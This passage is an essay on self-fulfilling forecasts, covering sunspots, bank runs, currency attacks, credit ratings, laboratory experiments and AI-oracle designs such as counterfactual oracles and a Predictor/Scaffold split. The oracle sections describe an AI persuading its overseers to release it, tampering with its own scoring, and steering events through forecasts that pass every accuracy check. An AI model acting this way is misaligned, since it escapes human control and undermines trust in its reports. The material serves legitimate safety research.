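A random announcement may even add new self-fulfilling outcomes. Cass and Shell also construct an economy that has only one equilibrium if everyone ignores sunspots, and at least one more if people pay attention to them. Two of its consumers can trade insurance against the sunspot before it occurs, but a third is born too late to take part. If everyone could buy such insurance and agreed on the odds, sunspots would have no effect, because people who dislike risk prefer the average of the two outcomes to a gamble between them.

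Aumann proves that if players start from the same beliefs and it is common knowledge that each does the best they can with their information, their behaviour must form a correlated equilibrium. Depositors will therefore act as if they were following some lottery, but it could be based on newspaper headlines or the weather. A forecaster with a long record of being right is more likely to become the one people follow, though laboratory experiments would need to test whether its record is enough.

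Even if everybody follows the draw, the outcome is no easier to predict before the draw. With one black ball in ten, the best advance forecast of a run is 10 per cent, and its average Brier loss is 0.09. With equal numbers of black and white balls, the loss is 0.25. The announcement helps people who can wait for it, but those who must decide earlier still face the lottery's full uncertainty.

People deciding whether to open an account are in this position. Shell points out that nobody would deposit money in a bank if they knew a run was coming. In the bank example, a depositor who does not yet know whether they will need cash early can expect about 1.18 if there is no run and 0.8 if there is one. If the only alternative were to keep 1 unit at home, and ignoring risk aversion, they would use the bank only if the chance of a run were below about 47 per cent. A forecaster that tossed a fair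 coin would make that chance 50 per cent, so nobody would deposit.

### Drawing lots when only one outcome is possible

A public random event cannot bring back outcomes that private information has eliminated. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, add such an event, unrelated to the currency, to the global game of currency attacks. The elimination argument applies exactly as it did without the event, so the event does not replace the common knowledge that traders have lost or give them a way to coordinate.

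In the earlier example with an attack cost of 0.3, traders with the lowest signals attack regardless of which ball the forecaster draws, so the reasoning leads to a threshold of 0.7 for either colour. A currency with a strength of 0.6 therefore collapses even if the forecaster draws "it will survive", and the forecast is wrong. The draw can affect only traders whose signal is exactly at the cutoff, who are a negligible share of the crowd.

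Heinemann and Illing show that a sunspot can determine which threshold traders use when several remain. For example, traders might use the lowest threshold after a white ball is drawn and the highest after a black one. In the earlier example of an accurate public estimate, these thresholds were 0.007 and 0.993, so the ball's color would determine the outcome for almost any currency in the critical range.

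Their result requires the draw to be independent of θ, and a forecaster that wanted to avoid false announcements could easily break this condition. For example, it might always announce "it will fall" if θ is zero or less and "it will survive" if θ is above 1, and draw lots only in between, where either forecast could come true. Traders who hear "it will fall" then know that θ is at most 1, so an attack by all of them would certainly succeed. Everyone attacking, whatever their signal, therefore becomes an equilibrium, and the old threshold of 0.7 remains one.

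### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses chance to change what the forecaster gains from its answer.

1. People ask a question whose answer an automatic system can later check, such as whether a government will default.
2. The oracle produces its forecast, and a random device decides whether anyone will see it.
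3. Usually people do see it. The oracle first receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then does the forecast appear.
4. Occasionally the device triggers an "erasure". Nobody ever reads the forecast. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

The oracle is scored only when nobody reads its forecast, and an unread forecast cannot change events. A forecast that people read can change events, but this doesn't affect the oracle's score. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the probability of default given that nobody reads the forecast.

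In the debt example, a forecaster scored on its published forecasts does best by announcing that default is certain. Suppose instead that it is scored only when its forecast is erased, and that lenders who see no forecast settle on a 50 per cent chance of default. On the scored occasions, announcing certain default then has an average Brier loss of 0.5, while announcing a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.25, so the forecaster is no longer rewarded for causing a default.

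Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed an oracle of unlimited intelligence that could write an answer persuading people to release it from confinement. Their design rewards the oracle only for answers that nobody reads, so it can't earn a reward by persuading people. This protection fails if the oracle can tamper with the automatic scoring.

They also tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast was published, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and its self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5. The network learned only from erasures, and its error on unread forecasts fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because it had learned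 to predict what companies would earn if no forecast were published.

### Keeping the forecast unread

The design requires people to sometimes act without a forecast. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work and the forecast is erased, the hospital must still test the treatment, or there is no outcome to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could predict this and would then forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

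Competing forecasters create the same difficulty even when everyone follows the rules. If two companies each withhold 2 per cent of their forecasts, at separate times, people can nearly always read one company's forecast when the other's is missing. Each system then learns from the effects of its rival's forecasts, which brings back the feedback loop of repeated retraining. The companies could prevent this by using the same random device, so that they withhold all forecasts on a question together. Rubi and Johannes likewise conclude that the safety of counterfactual oracles depends partly on how several of them interact.

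Withholding so few forecasts also makes learning slow. Measuring a default rate near 50 per cent with a typical error of five percentage points takes about 100 scored cases. If the system withholds 2 per cent of its forecasts, it has to answer about 5,000 questions to collect that many cases. Withholding more would speed this up but leave more people without a forecast.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. People can then read every forecast, but each forecast depends on how well the system models a world without that forecast, and there are no real erasures to check this against.

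Even a real erasure may not show what the market would do on its own. Lenders who are used to a monthly forecast will notice when it is missing. The device chose the month at random, so the forecast's absence gives no information about the government's finances, but lenders can still coordinate on it, as they can on any other sunspot. If they refused to lend whenever the forecast was missing, every scored case would end in default. The oracle would learn that default was certain and announce this in all the other months, and lenders would believe it and refuse to lend in those months too.

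### Publishing the market's own expectation

Suppose none of these problems arises, and lenders without a forecast settle on a 50 per cent chance of default. The oracle then reports 0.5, lenders act on the report, and it proves correct. A forecast of 0.1 would have been equally correct and would have cut the risk of default by four fifths. The counterfactual oracle has no preference for 0.5, but it selects that outcome because it repeats whatever people would have expected without a forecast.

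Publication may also make that outcome harder to leave. Before publication, some lenders might have doubted that the others were so pessimistic, and a run of good news might have moved them all to 0.1. Afterwards, they have all read the same trusted forecast of 0.5 and know that the others have too.

The unread forecast can also create an outcome that never occurs without it. Suppose that when lenders see no forecast, they stay calm in 80 per cent of cases, and the default rate is then 10 per cent. In the other 20 per cent of cases they refuse to lend, which makes default certain. The overall default rate is 28 per cent, so the oracle reports that figure. It is just low enough to keep lenders calm, so publishing it lowers the default rate from 28 to 10 per cent. If lenders refuse in 21 per cent of cases instead, the oracle reports about 29 per cent. Lenders who read this ask for more interest,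 which raises the default rate from 29 to 50 per cent.

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". People who ask a question know they will read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false. A lender deciding whether to buy a bond needs to know how likely default is now that the forecast is public. In the startup example, the founder's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, so the counterfactual oracle reports 0.4. Once investors have read this, her chance is 0.31.

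The inaccuracy helps her, though. An oracle that kept updating on the effects of its own announcements would end up at an accurate forecast of 0.1. The counterfactual oracle learns nothing from published cases, so it keeps announcing 0.4 and her chance of success stays at 0.31, about three times what it would be after the accurate forecast.

Another defense of the design is that it leaves the choice to people. The oracle describes what will happen without its help, and people decide whether to accept that outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* comes close to this view when it says that warnings about future risks should become self-negating prophecies. A central bank that reads 0.5 could guarantee the government's debt and prevent the defaults.

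This defence works well for readers who can change the outcome by themselves. It is much weaker for a crowd of lenders, because none of them can bring about the calm outcome alone. Each can only respond to what the others will probably do, and a forecast of 0.5 gives each a reason to charge more. Even if they understand that the number describes a market without a forecast, they still have to guess how the others will react to it, and the unread forecast cannot help with that. Someone must then choose among the forecasts that would be correct after publication. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives this task to separate software that follows explicit, audited criteria.

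## Fixing the selection rule in advance

Separate software can choose among self-fulfilling forecasts in place of the AI system that makes the predictions. But, as Heitzig says, "choosing among them is an act", and somebody still has to decide who performs that act and by what rule.

An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how far a forecaster can steer events by choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts. A counter moves one step left or right each turn, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling. Suppose the forecaster announces 3/4 whenever the counter is to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. Starting from 0, the counter reaches 10 after 20 turns on average and then stays close to it. Every forecast is correct, so checking the forecaster's accuracy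 would not reveal the steering.

### Separating prediction from selection

Bengio and colleagues divide the system into a Predictor, a neural network that estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, code that decides what to publish. Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of past records and never reward it for what happens after people read its answers.

Before publishing a forecast of government default, the Scaffold can query the Predictor for the probability of default if the announced figure were 10 per cent, 50 per cent or any other number. The Predictor has to treat the announcement as an intervention, as if someone had set the number by hand. Otherwise it might treat an announcement of 50 per cent as evidence that the government was already in trouble, and so confuse the effect of the announcement with the reasons for it. Each of these queries has a single answer, so the Predictor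 does not select among self-fulfilling outcomes.

The Scaffold then looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(default | do(announce q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks an intervention. This is the earlier condition p = g(p), with an estimate in place of the true reaction function. Bengio and colleagues call it the performative prediction consistency constraint, and they note that it may have several solutions or none. If it has none, the Scaffold can publish the number with the smallest mismatch. On the road that jams whenever the announced chance of a jam is below one half, that number is 0.5. The road then stays clear, so the forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points, and no other single number does better.

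If there are several solutions, the Scaffold has to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would accept criteria based on the Predictor's fit to its training records, its calibration on them, its results on fixed tests, the size of the mismatch, and the Predictor's estimates of harm. Most of these can't select a forecast in the debt example. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 all have a mismatch of zero, and the Predictor's record on past data is the same whichever one the Scaffold publishes. The harm estimates do distinguish them, because the Scaffold can prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of an outcome its designers have defined as harmful.

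Penalizing default in the forecaster's own score would also select 0.1, but it would give the forecaster a stake in the outcome. Here the preference against default is in the Scaffold, and the Predictor gains nothing by distorting its estimates.

The Predictor could still be wrong, or training could accidentally produce one whose errors steer the Scaffold. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor is very unlikely, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and nothing in the training favours them. Their argument covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it may not cover a debt crisis. If the Predictor wrongly estimated that announcing 0.1 would lead to a default rate of 0.5, that one error would make the Scaffold reject the calm forecast.

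### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of picking one. Let f(C) be the probability that results when the oracle announces the set C. The obvious requirement, that f(C) be in C, is too weak. In the startup example, {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy it and have no number in common, so there is no single smallest set to report. The range from 0 to 1 always satisfies it but gives no information. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down, such as an investor who hears "10 or 90 per cent" and decides to believe 90.

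Heitzig therefore requires that

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right-hand side is the set of probabilities that could result when readers narrow the announced set to some reading C′. The announced set must contain exactly these probabilities. One possible reading is the empty set, which represents the oracle declining to answer, so the announced set always contains the baseline probability that results in that case.

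Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle reports the smallest, which the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees exists. To see why, call a set safe if every reading of it leads to a result inside it. The full range from 0 to 1 is safe. Let M be the set of numbers that belong to every safe set. Any reading of M is also a reading of every safe set, so its result belongs to all of them and therefore to M. This makes M safe, and no safe set is smaller. Every number in M is also the result of some reading of M. Otherwise, we could remove all the numbers that are not and have a smaller safe set, because every reading of what remained would also be a reading of M.

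Unlike the 1954 proof that a correct forecast exists, this argument doesn't need a continuous reaction, and it gives an answer even for the road with no correct single forecast. If any announcement makes the road certain either to jam or to stay clear, the answer is the set {0, 1}, which is true but doesn't help a driver.

The oracle can build the set starting from the baseline. It adds the result of announcing the baseline, then repeatedly adds the results of announcing every combination of the numbers it has so far, along with any limit those numbers approach. If the forecast can't affect the event, the set contains only the baseline.

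For the startup, Heitzig assumes that investors respond to the middle of the announced range, and that a vaguer answer pulls the founder's chances towards the baseline of 0.4. The smallest set then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered points from there up to 0.40. It leaves out the correct forecasts 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline is below the unstable point at 0.8, and no way of interpreting the set moves her chances past that point. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version, which starts with the baseline and all the correct forecasts in the set and produces the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. When investors hear that range, the founder's chance is about 0.41, almost exactly what it would have been without a forecast.

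Scattered points are awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that reports only intervals. A theorem then gives the answer directly, under two assumptions:

- The result changes continuously with the announced number and never falls as that number rises.
- Announcing a range never produces a result outside the range of results that its individual numbers would produce.

The answer is the interval between the baseline and the fixed point that repeated updating from the baseline leads to. For the startup, updating from 0.40 leads to 0.1, so the oracle reports "10 to 40 per cent". (Heitzig's investors break the second assumption in places, but the interval comes out the same.)

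Ending the interval at the nearest stable forecast can make the oracle's report false. If the baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable forecast would be 0.9, and the oracle would report 60 to 90 per cent. But if investors settled on 60 per cent, they would give the founder a 54 per cent chance, which is outside that interval. The theorem's interval, 10 to 60 per cent, contains it.

How readers interpret the interval still affects the outcome. The founder's chance is 10 per cent if investors who hear "10 to 40 per cent" act on the lowest number, and 31 per cent if they act on the highest. Heitzig accepts this because people consult an oracle in order to act on its answer.

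### Four rules for the same government

The table compares four rules for the forecaster in the debt example. The forecaster could announce the correct forecast with the lowest chance of default, report Heitzig's smallest interval, report what would happen if nobody saw a forecast, or publish nothing. The results depend on how lenders behave when they see no forecast, so the table covers three possibilities for that behavior. Each entry shows the announcement and the resulting chance of default.

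| Rule | Without a forecast, lenders expect a 50% chance of default | Without a forecast, lenders stay calm in 80% of cases and otherwise refuse to lend | Lenders treat silence as a warning and refuse to lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 0.1; 10% | 0.1; 10% | 0.1; 10% |
| Smallest interval | 0.5; 50% | 0.10 to 0.28; 10% | 1; 100% |
| Outcome expected without a forecast | 0.5; 50% | 0.28; 10% | 1; 100% |
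| Abstention | Nothing; 50% | Nothing; 28% | Nothing; 100% |

In the column where lenders expect a 50 per cent chance of default, announcing the baseline reproduces it, so the smallest interval is a single number and Heitzig's rule has the same effect as a counterfactual forecast. Where lenders usually stay calm, both rules start from the baseline of 28 per cent, and Heitzig's rule gives an interval from 10 to 28 per cent. Lenders who believe any number in that interval ask for a repayment of at most 1.39, which the government can make nine times out of ten. The resulting 10 per cent chance of default is within the interval but makes the counterfactual forecast of 28 per cent false once lenders have read it.

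The least-harm rule does best throughout the table, but the table counts only defaults and assumes that lenders act on the forecast. Lenders could all ignore the forecast, whether it was chosen by this rule or drawn by lot. Only a measure such as a government guarantee would rule out the worse outcomes.

### Defining harm and staying truthful

When a government's finances are bad enough, there is no good forecast for the least-harm rule to select. Suppose the government needs to raise 1.3 instead of 1, so that certain default is the only correct forecast. If the forecaster falsely announced a default probability of 0.1 and lenders believed it, they would ask for a repayment of 1.44, which the government could make half the time. The lie would halve the chance of default, but lenders would get back an average of 0.72 for the 1.3 they had lent.

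A rule that only minimized defaults would select this lie. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the harm criterion applies only to forecasts that meet the consistency constraint, so the Scaffold would have to announce the default or publish nothing. Lenders have reason to believe a forecast of 0.1 in good years only if the forecaster would announce a default in bad ones.

Truthful calm forecasts could encourage risky borrowing. In Ayres and colleagues' simulated Spain, the government borrowed less because it feared high interest rates. If a government knew that the forecaster would announce the calm outcome whenever that outcome was possible, it might borrow 1.26, the most it can raise while 0.1 is still a correct forecast. A small setback would then make default certain.

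The definition of harm also needs a time limit. A run may bring forward the failure of a bank that would fail anyway, as probably happened at IndyMac. A rule that counted only this year's failures would favour delay, even if the bank's losses grew in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to people and call it a "very difficult normative question". The Predictor can help by evaluating several interpretations of the definition, so that the Scaffold can be cautious where they conflict, but it can't determine whose losses ought to count.

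A designer might try to avoid choosing among correct forecasts by treating them all alike. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves a similar result about rankings. If the records contain nothing that distinguishes two tied competitors, no rule that ignores their names can rank one above the other without outside help such as a coin toss. If the rule may leave competitors tied, two natural conditions determine a single best answer. This resembles Heitzig's case for reporting a set, but the forecasts in the debt example are easy to tell apart, since one means a 10 per cent chance of default and another means certain default. The forecaster lacks only the authority to say which is better. People might readily grant it that authority for government debt but refuse it for an uprising against an unpopular regime.

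### How readers react to a range

Heitzig's rule doesn't need a definition of harm, but it depends heavily on the baseline, which is what happens when the oracle gives no forecast. If lenders without a forecast stay calm in 79 per cent of cases instead of 80, the smallest interval changes from "10 to 28 per cent" to "29 to 50 per cent", and defaults jump as much as they do under a counterfactual forecast. If the oracle always answers, there may be no data on that baseline.

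The outcome under the rule also depends on how people react to ambiguity. The even-handed interval for the debt example runs from 10 to 100 per cent. If lenders act on its worst number, they refuse to lend and the government defaults. The announcement is still correct by Heitzig's standard, because 100 per cent is in the interval.

*Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2023) shows how doubts about information can by themselves select an outcome. In one example, each person who invests in a project gains 2 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The project succeeds only if more than two thirds of people invest and conditions are good, which has a 50% chance. If people know nothing more, everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria.

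Suppose each person gets a private report on conditions. The reports could be anything from worthless to perfectly accurate, and people judge investing by its worst case. Those with a bad report fear that it is accurate, so they stay out. Those with a good report fear that the reports are worthless. In that case, half of the others would have bad reports and stay out, and the project would fail. So nobody invests, and this is now the only equilibrium.

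Ui finds that when the quality of information is more ambiguous, more people choose the action with a fixed payoff. For a lender, that means refusing to renew a loan, and for a currency trader, it means not attacking the currency. Greater ambiguity therefore makes a debt crisis more likely and a currency crisis less likely. Ui studies doubts about the accuracy of private information, so applying this result to published ranges is an inference. It suggests that a wide range could make currency traders less likely to attack and lenders less likely to renew loans.

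### Estimating reactions that nobody has observed

Both the least-harm rule and the set rule require the forecaster to predict how people would respond to announcements it has never made. If it has announced 0.1 every year, its records don't show what lenders would do after hearing 0.5, or "10 to 28 per cent". Heitzig lists this as an open question.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove that data may be unable to settle such questions when people react strongly to a forecast. They study sets of possible outcomes instead of sets of probabilities. If outcomes may change by as much as the forecast does, or more, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee a set that is reliable at the stable forecast and excludes at least one possible outcome.

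The proof compares two nearly identical worlds. In one, an event's true chance is always one percentage point above the announced chance, up to a maximum of 99 per cent. In the other, it is always one point below, down to a minimum of 1 per cent. The only stable forecasts are 99 per cent in the first world and 1 per cent in the second. A forecaster who announces 50 per cent needs thousands of cases to tell a true rate of 51 per cent from one of 49, and would need more if the gap were smaller. Reliable sets are possible if the true chance moves less than the forecast does, but they take more data than for events that forecasts don't affect. They take about four times as much when the true chance moves half as far as the forecast, and about 100 times as much when it moves nine tenths as far.

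### When a trusted forecaster says nothing

Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set limit or more, compared with publishing nothing. The log-odds are ln(h/(1 − h)), where h is the estimated chance of harm. If the chance of default is 28 per cent without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of 50 per cent would raise it to 50 per cent, the log-odds would rise by 0.94, so a limit of 0.5 would block the forecast.

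This safeguard fails if lenders treat silence as a warning and refuse to lend. Default is then certain without a forecast, so no announcement can make it more likely, and the safeguard would allow even a forecast of certain default. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes withholding a forecast is the cautious option, and that cases where it is risky need separate analysis. Heitzig suggests estimating harm as a range and using the top of that range to decide whether to publish, abstain or refer the matter to people. Referring it to people may help, but lenders will still notice the missing forecast.

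Lenders have good reason to be alarmed by a forecaster's silence if it stays silent only about bad cases. Suppose it covers 100 governments, and 90 are like the one in the debt example. The other ten have a 50 per cent chance of default even at low interest rates, and the forecaster would rather not say so. If it publishes 0.1 for the 90 sound governments, lenders can infer that the other ten are the bad cases, and they ask those ten for the same repayment as if it had announced 0.5.

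To hide the ten weak governments, the forecaster would also have to stay silent about at least 12 sound ones. Lenders who can't tell these 22 apart, and who expect low interest rates to last, put the average chance of default at 28 per cent and ask for a repayment of 1.39. The sound governments can make that payment nine times out of ten, but they would owe only 1.11 if the forecaster had published. With only 11 sound governments, lenders would need 1.41, which the sound governments could repay only half the time. Even with 12, a shared fear of high interest rates could raise the default rate of the whole group to 50 per cent.

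Economists have studied the same difficulty for governments and central banks, whose decision to intervene also reveals information. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, show that this information can bring back several equilibria where private information alone would leave only one. People's expectations then determine both the outcome and the best policy, so the policy maker is trapped. An earlier version, *Coordination and Policy Traps*, explains that a policy maker will pay to defend a currency only when fundamentals are moderate. Traders who see the defence therefore learn roughly how strong the currency is, and they can coordinate on different responses to it. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, finds in one model that when people's private information is fairly imprecise, the ability to signal helps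 a policy maker with strong fundamentals and hurts one with weak fundamentals.

A forecaster bound by a published rule has less freedom than these policy makers, who act after seeing the fundamentals. But if the rule depends on a government's condition, lenders who know the rule can infer something about that condition even from the forecaster's silence. The forecaster could avoid this by deciding, before looking at any government's finances, never to publish forecasts of sovereign default. Lenders would then learn nothing about any particular government from its silence. They would also lose the forecasts that might have kept them calm, and would have to coordinate on something else, such as a newspaper or a rival forecaster.

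## Evidence from experiments, credit ratings and simulated depositors

We need evidence to know whether people would follow a trusted forecaster or settle on an outcome without one. Economists have paid volunteers to play out currency attacks and bank runs in the laboratory. Credit-rating agencies have published influential forecasts of default for more than a century. Researchers have also recently begun to simulate depositors with language models.

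### Currency attacks in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the single-threshold argument on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. They ran 25 sessions of 15 people each, two of them with people who had already played. Each person chose between a fixed payment of 20 or 50 points (option A) and an attack (option B), which paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90 and represented the weakness of the currency, so an attack needed fewer people to succeed when Y was higher. In the harder of two versions, an attack needed 10 of the 15 people when Y was 40, but only 5 when it was 60.

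In 13 sessions everyone saw the exact value of Y. In the other 12, each person saw a private number within 10 points of it. Everybody made 160 choices, in rounds of ten, and learned after each round how many people had chosen B.

In the harder version with a safe payment of 20, exact public information makes both outcomes self-fulfilling for any Y between 20 and 76. With private information, there is in theory a single cutoff, about 42, above which people should attack. The 1 − c rule doesn't give this number directly because the prize in this game grows as the currency weakens. The table shows the average cutoffs that first-time players used. A lower cutoff means they attacked more readily.

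| Safe payment and version | Lowest self-fulfilling cutoff with public information | Predicted cutoff with private information | Observed, private information | Observed, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, harder | 20 | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| 20, easier | 20 | 32 | 30 | 26 |
| 50, harder | 50 | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| 50, easier | 50 | 61 | 55 | 53 |

The elimination argument can take dozens of steps of reasoning, and other experiments suggest that people rarely get beyond three. Yet a first-time player's choices in a round fitted one sensible cutoff about 92 per cent of the time. Many players wrote afterwards that they chose B whenever the number exceeded the safe payment by some margin, often 10 or 20 points, and adjusted the margin as they went along. This supports Morris and Shin's reply that a simple rule and some trial and error can replace the long reasoning.

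The predicted cutoff was about right when the safe payment was 20 and much too high when it was 50. In all ten groups with private information, the harder version and a safe payment of 50, every currency weaker than about 60 fell. Under the theory, an attack at Y = 61 would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of success, so a forecaster who relied on it would have been badly wrong. But global-game theory correctly predicted that a higher safe payment would raise the cutoff and an easier attack would lower it.

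In the harder version with a safe payment of 20, the nine first-time groups with public information had thresholds between about 33 and 48, well inside the critical range of 20 to 76. Similar groups could have differed much more if exact public information had let expectations alone determine the outcome. The ten groups with private information varied almost as much as the public-information groups, from 38 to 50, although theory allowed them only one outcome. Most of the variation therefore probably came from differences between the people in each group. This variation would still make forecasting difficult, because a currency at Y = 39 would have fallen in some of the public-information groups and survived in others.

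Each group was consistent once it had settled. In 24 of the 26 stages with public information, a single value of Y separated all failed attacks from successful ones. With private information, this happened in 9 of 24 stages, partly because random errors in people's signals could decide close cases. Public information made a successful attack more likely, by about 3 percentage points. In the published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) conclude that groups were about equally predictable with either kind of information.

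A group's past also affected its threshold. When the safe payment was 20, groups that had started with a safe payment of 50 began attacking at a value of Y about 5 points lower than other groups did. At 50, an attack had needed fewer people when it first became profitable, and Heinemann and colleagues suggest that those groups had learned to trust one another to coordinate. Their history helped select the outcome, much as the starting forecast does in repeated retraining.

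In a two-player experiment published in 2020, Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino varied the accuracy of players' private signals. In theory, players should approach the risk-dominant cutoff as signals become very precise, but these players moved towards the cutoff that earned both of them the most. When asked what they expected of their partners, players with precise signals were too optimistic that the partner would take the risky action, and those with noisy signals were too pessimistic.

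This optimism would endanger a currency but protect a bank, because speculators earn most if they all attack and depositors earn most if they all stay. Heinemann and colleagues similarly advise a central bank that wants to avoid attacks not to give speculators exact public information, but advise a firm that depends on many lenders to give all of them the same precise figures.

### Random announcements

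In an experiment published in 2005, John Duffy and Eric Fisher set up markets in which a high price and a low price could each be self-fulfilling. Before trading, they announced a randomly chosen forecast, either "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". The students in Frankfurt and Barcelona had seen information about the currency but no forecast of what the other students would do.

In markets where traders submitted bids and all trades took place at one price, prices followed the announcement in every session. Where traders could watch one another's bids and deals, prices followed it only in some sessions. A forecast may therefore have the most influence before people can see what others are doing. Once a queue has formed outside a bank, it gives depositors better evidence of what others are doing than the forecast does. Forecasts of sunshine or rain didn't coordinate the traders,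 presumably because nobody could tell which weather went with which price.

Jasmina Arifovic and Janet Hua Jiang tested whether random forecasts of withdrawals affected people's choices in a bank-run game. The effect depended on how many depositors had to stay for staying to be worthwhile. Whatever the forecast, people stayed if a small share was enough and ran if nearly everyone had to stay. The forecast affected their choices only in between, where they could not easily guess what the others would do. In earlier experiments without forecasts, Arifovic, Jiang and Yiping Xu found that groups settled on staying if about half of the depositors or fewer had to stay, and on running if more than about four fifths did.

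In the bank with 100 depositors, waiting pays better than withdrawing only if at least about two thirds of the 80 patient depositors wait. That puts the bank in the middle range, where a forecast might decide the outcome. If a bank needed only a third of them to wait, a forecast of a run would be self-fulfilling in theory, but these results suggest that people would ignore it. The range in which a forecaster has influence may therefore be much narrower than the critical range in the models. However, the experiments used small groups and small sums, and the forecasts had no record of success.

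A random signal can coordinate people even if they receive it privately. In a coordination game studied by Fehr, Heinemann and a colleague, players readily followed conspicuous public signals that had no bearing on their payoffs. They sometimes followed private signals too, if those were highly correlated, although doing so was not an equilibrium. Players moved further from the risk-dominant choice when the signals agreed more closely and were easier to combine. People who separately ask one AI model the same question receive private signals of roughly this kind, and they might coordinate on the answers even where doing so is not an equilibrium.

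People also rely on public information that is relevant to their payoffs. In a later currency-attack experiment, players received one public and one private signal about the state of the economy and put more weight on the public one.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies are probably the best-studied influential forecasters. A rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Three agencies issue most of the world's ratings, and lenders act on them.

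Arnoud Boot, Todd Milbourn and Anjolein Schmeits argued in 2006 that a credit rating can determine which of several self-fulfilling outcomes occurs. Investors who expect a firm to gamble charge it more interest, which makes gambling more attractive to the firm. If enough investors have to follow the rating, perhaps because their own rules forbid them to hold low-rated bonds, the other investors have good reason to follow it too. Depositors have no such reason to act on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag. An AI forecaster could gain similar influence over outcomes if funds or regulators wrote its forecasts into their rules.

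In Mark Carlson and Galina Hale's model, lenders decide whether to renew a loan. The lenders' private information narrows the possible outcomes to one, but adding a rating agency can make several possible again, because its rating is public.

Gustavo Manso's 2013 model covers borrowers whose interest rate rises when their rating falls. The higher rate makes default more likely, so a harsh rating and a lenient one can both be accurate. Even if the agency aims only at accuracy, a small shock can lead to a downgrade of several grades at once, or to immediate default. Manso concludes that agencies should consider the borrower's survival as well as accuracy, which is close to the least-harm rule for choosing among correct forecasts. He also finds that more competition between agencies can lower ratings and increase defaults.

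A rating's effect on borrowing costs is hard to measure because agencies and investors read the same news. A government's borrowing costs often rise around a downgrade, but they might have risen without it. One way around this problem is to study an agency's mistake. On 10 November 2011, Standard & Poor's sent some subscribers a message suggesting that it had downgraded France, which it had not, and corrected the message within hours. French borrowing costs rose that day, but investors were also worried about Italy, so it is unclear from that day alone how much the message contributed.

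A cleaner case is from 2010, when Moody's moved its ratings of American states and cities onto the scale it used for other borrowers. Many local governments received a higher rating as a result, although their finances had not changed. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen found that these governments' borrowing costs then fell relative to those of governments whose ratings had stayed the same.

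So a rating probably affects what a government pays to borrow, at least a local government, but the reason is less certain. Some investors may have taken the higher rating as new information. Others may have bought the bonds because their own rules allowed it for the first time. Some may have bought because they expected others to buy, and only this last reason would be coordination. Lower borrowing costs also make a rating self-fulfilling only if they change the chance of default. American local governments default so rarely that such a change would be very hard to detect.

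### Language models as depositors

On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew more than $40 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next day. The run was far larger and faster than IndyMac's. Insurance covered only a small part of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, so the customers who held the rest had good reason to withdraw if others did.

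Economists could call the trigger a sunspot, but Rajan and Ruaño (2026) object in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* that this helps only after a run has happened. Supervisors can't measure a sunspot or put one in a stress test, but they can, at least in principle, measure who reads whose messages. Studies of the March 2023 runs suggest that these connections mattered. Payments data show run-like withdrawals at 22 banks, mostly by a few large depositors at banks with weak finances, and activity on Twitter appears to have fuelled the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

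In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, a language model plays each depositor. It reads a description of the situation, including other depositors' posts, decides whether to withdraw or stay, and can write a post of its own. Depositors differ in how cautious they are and in whether they trust the bank's figures or other people more. The bank pays out its cash first, then sells assets at a discount, and can process only a limited number of withdrawals each round.

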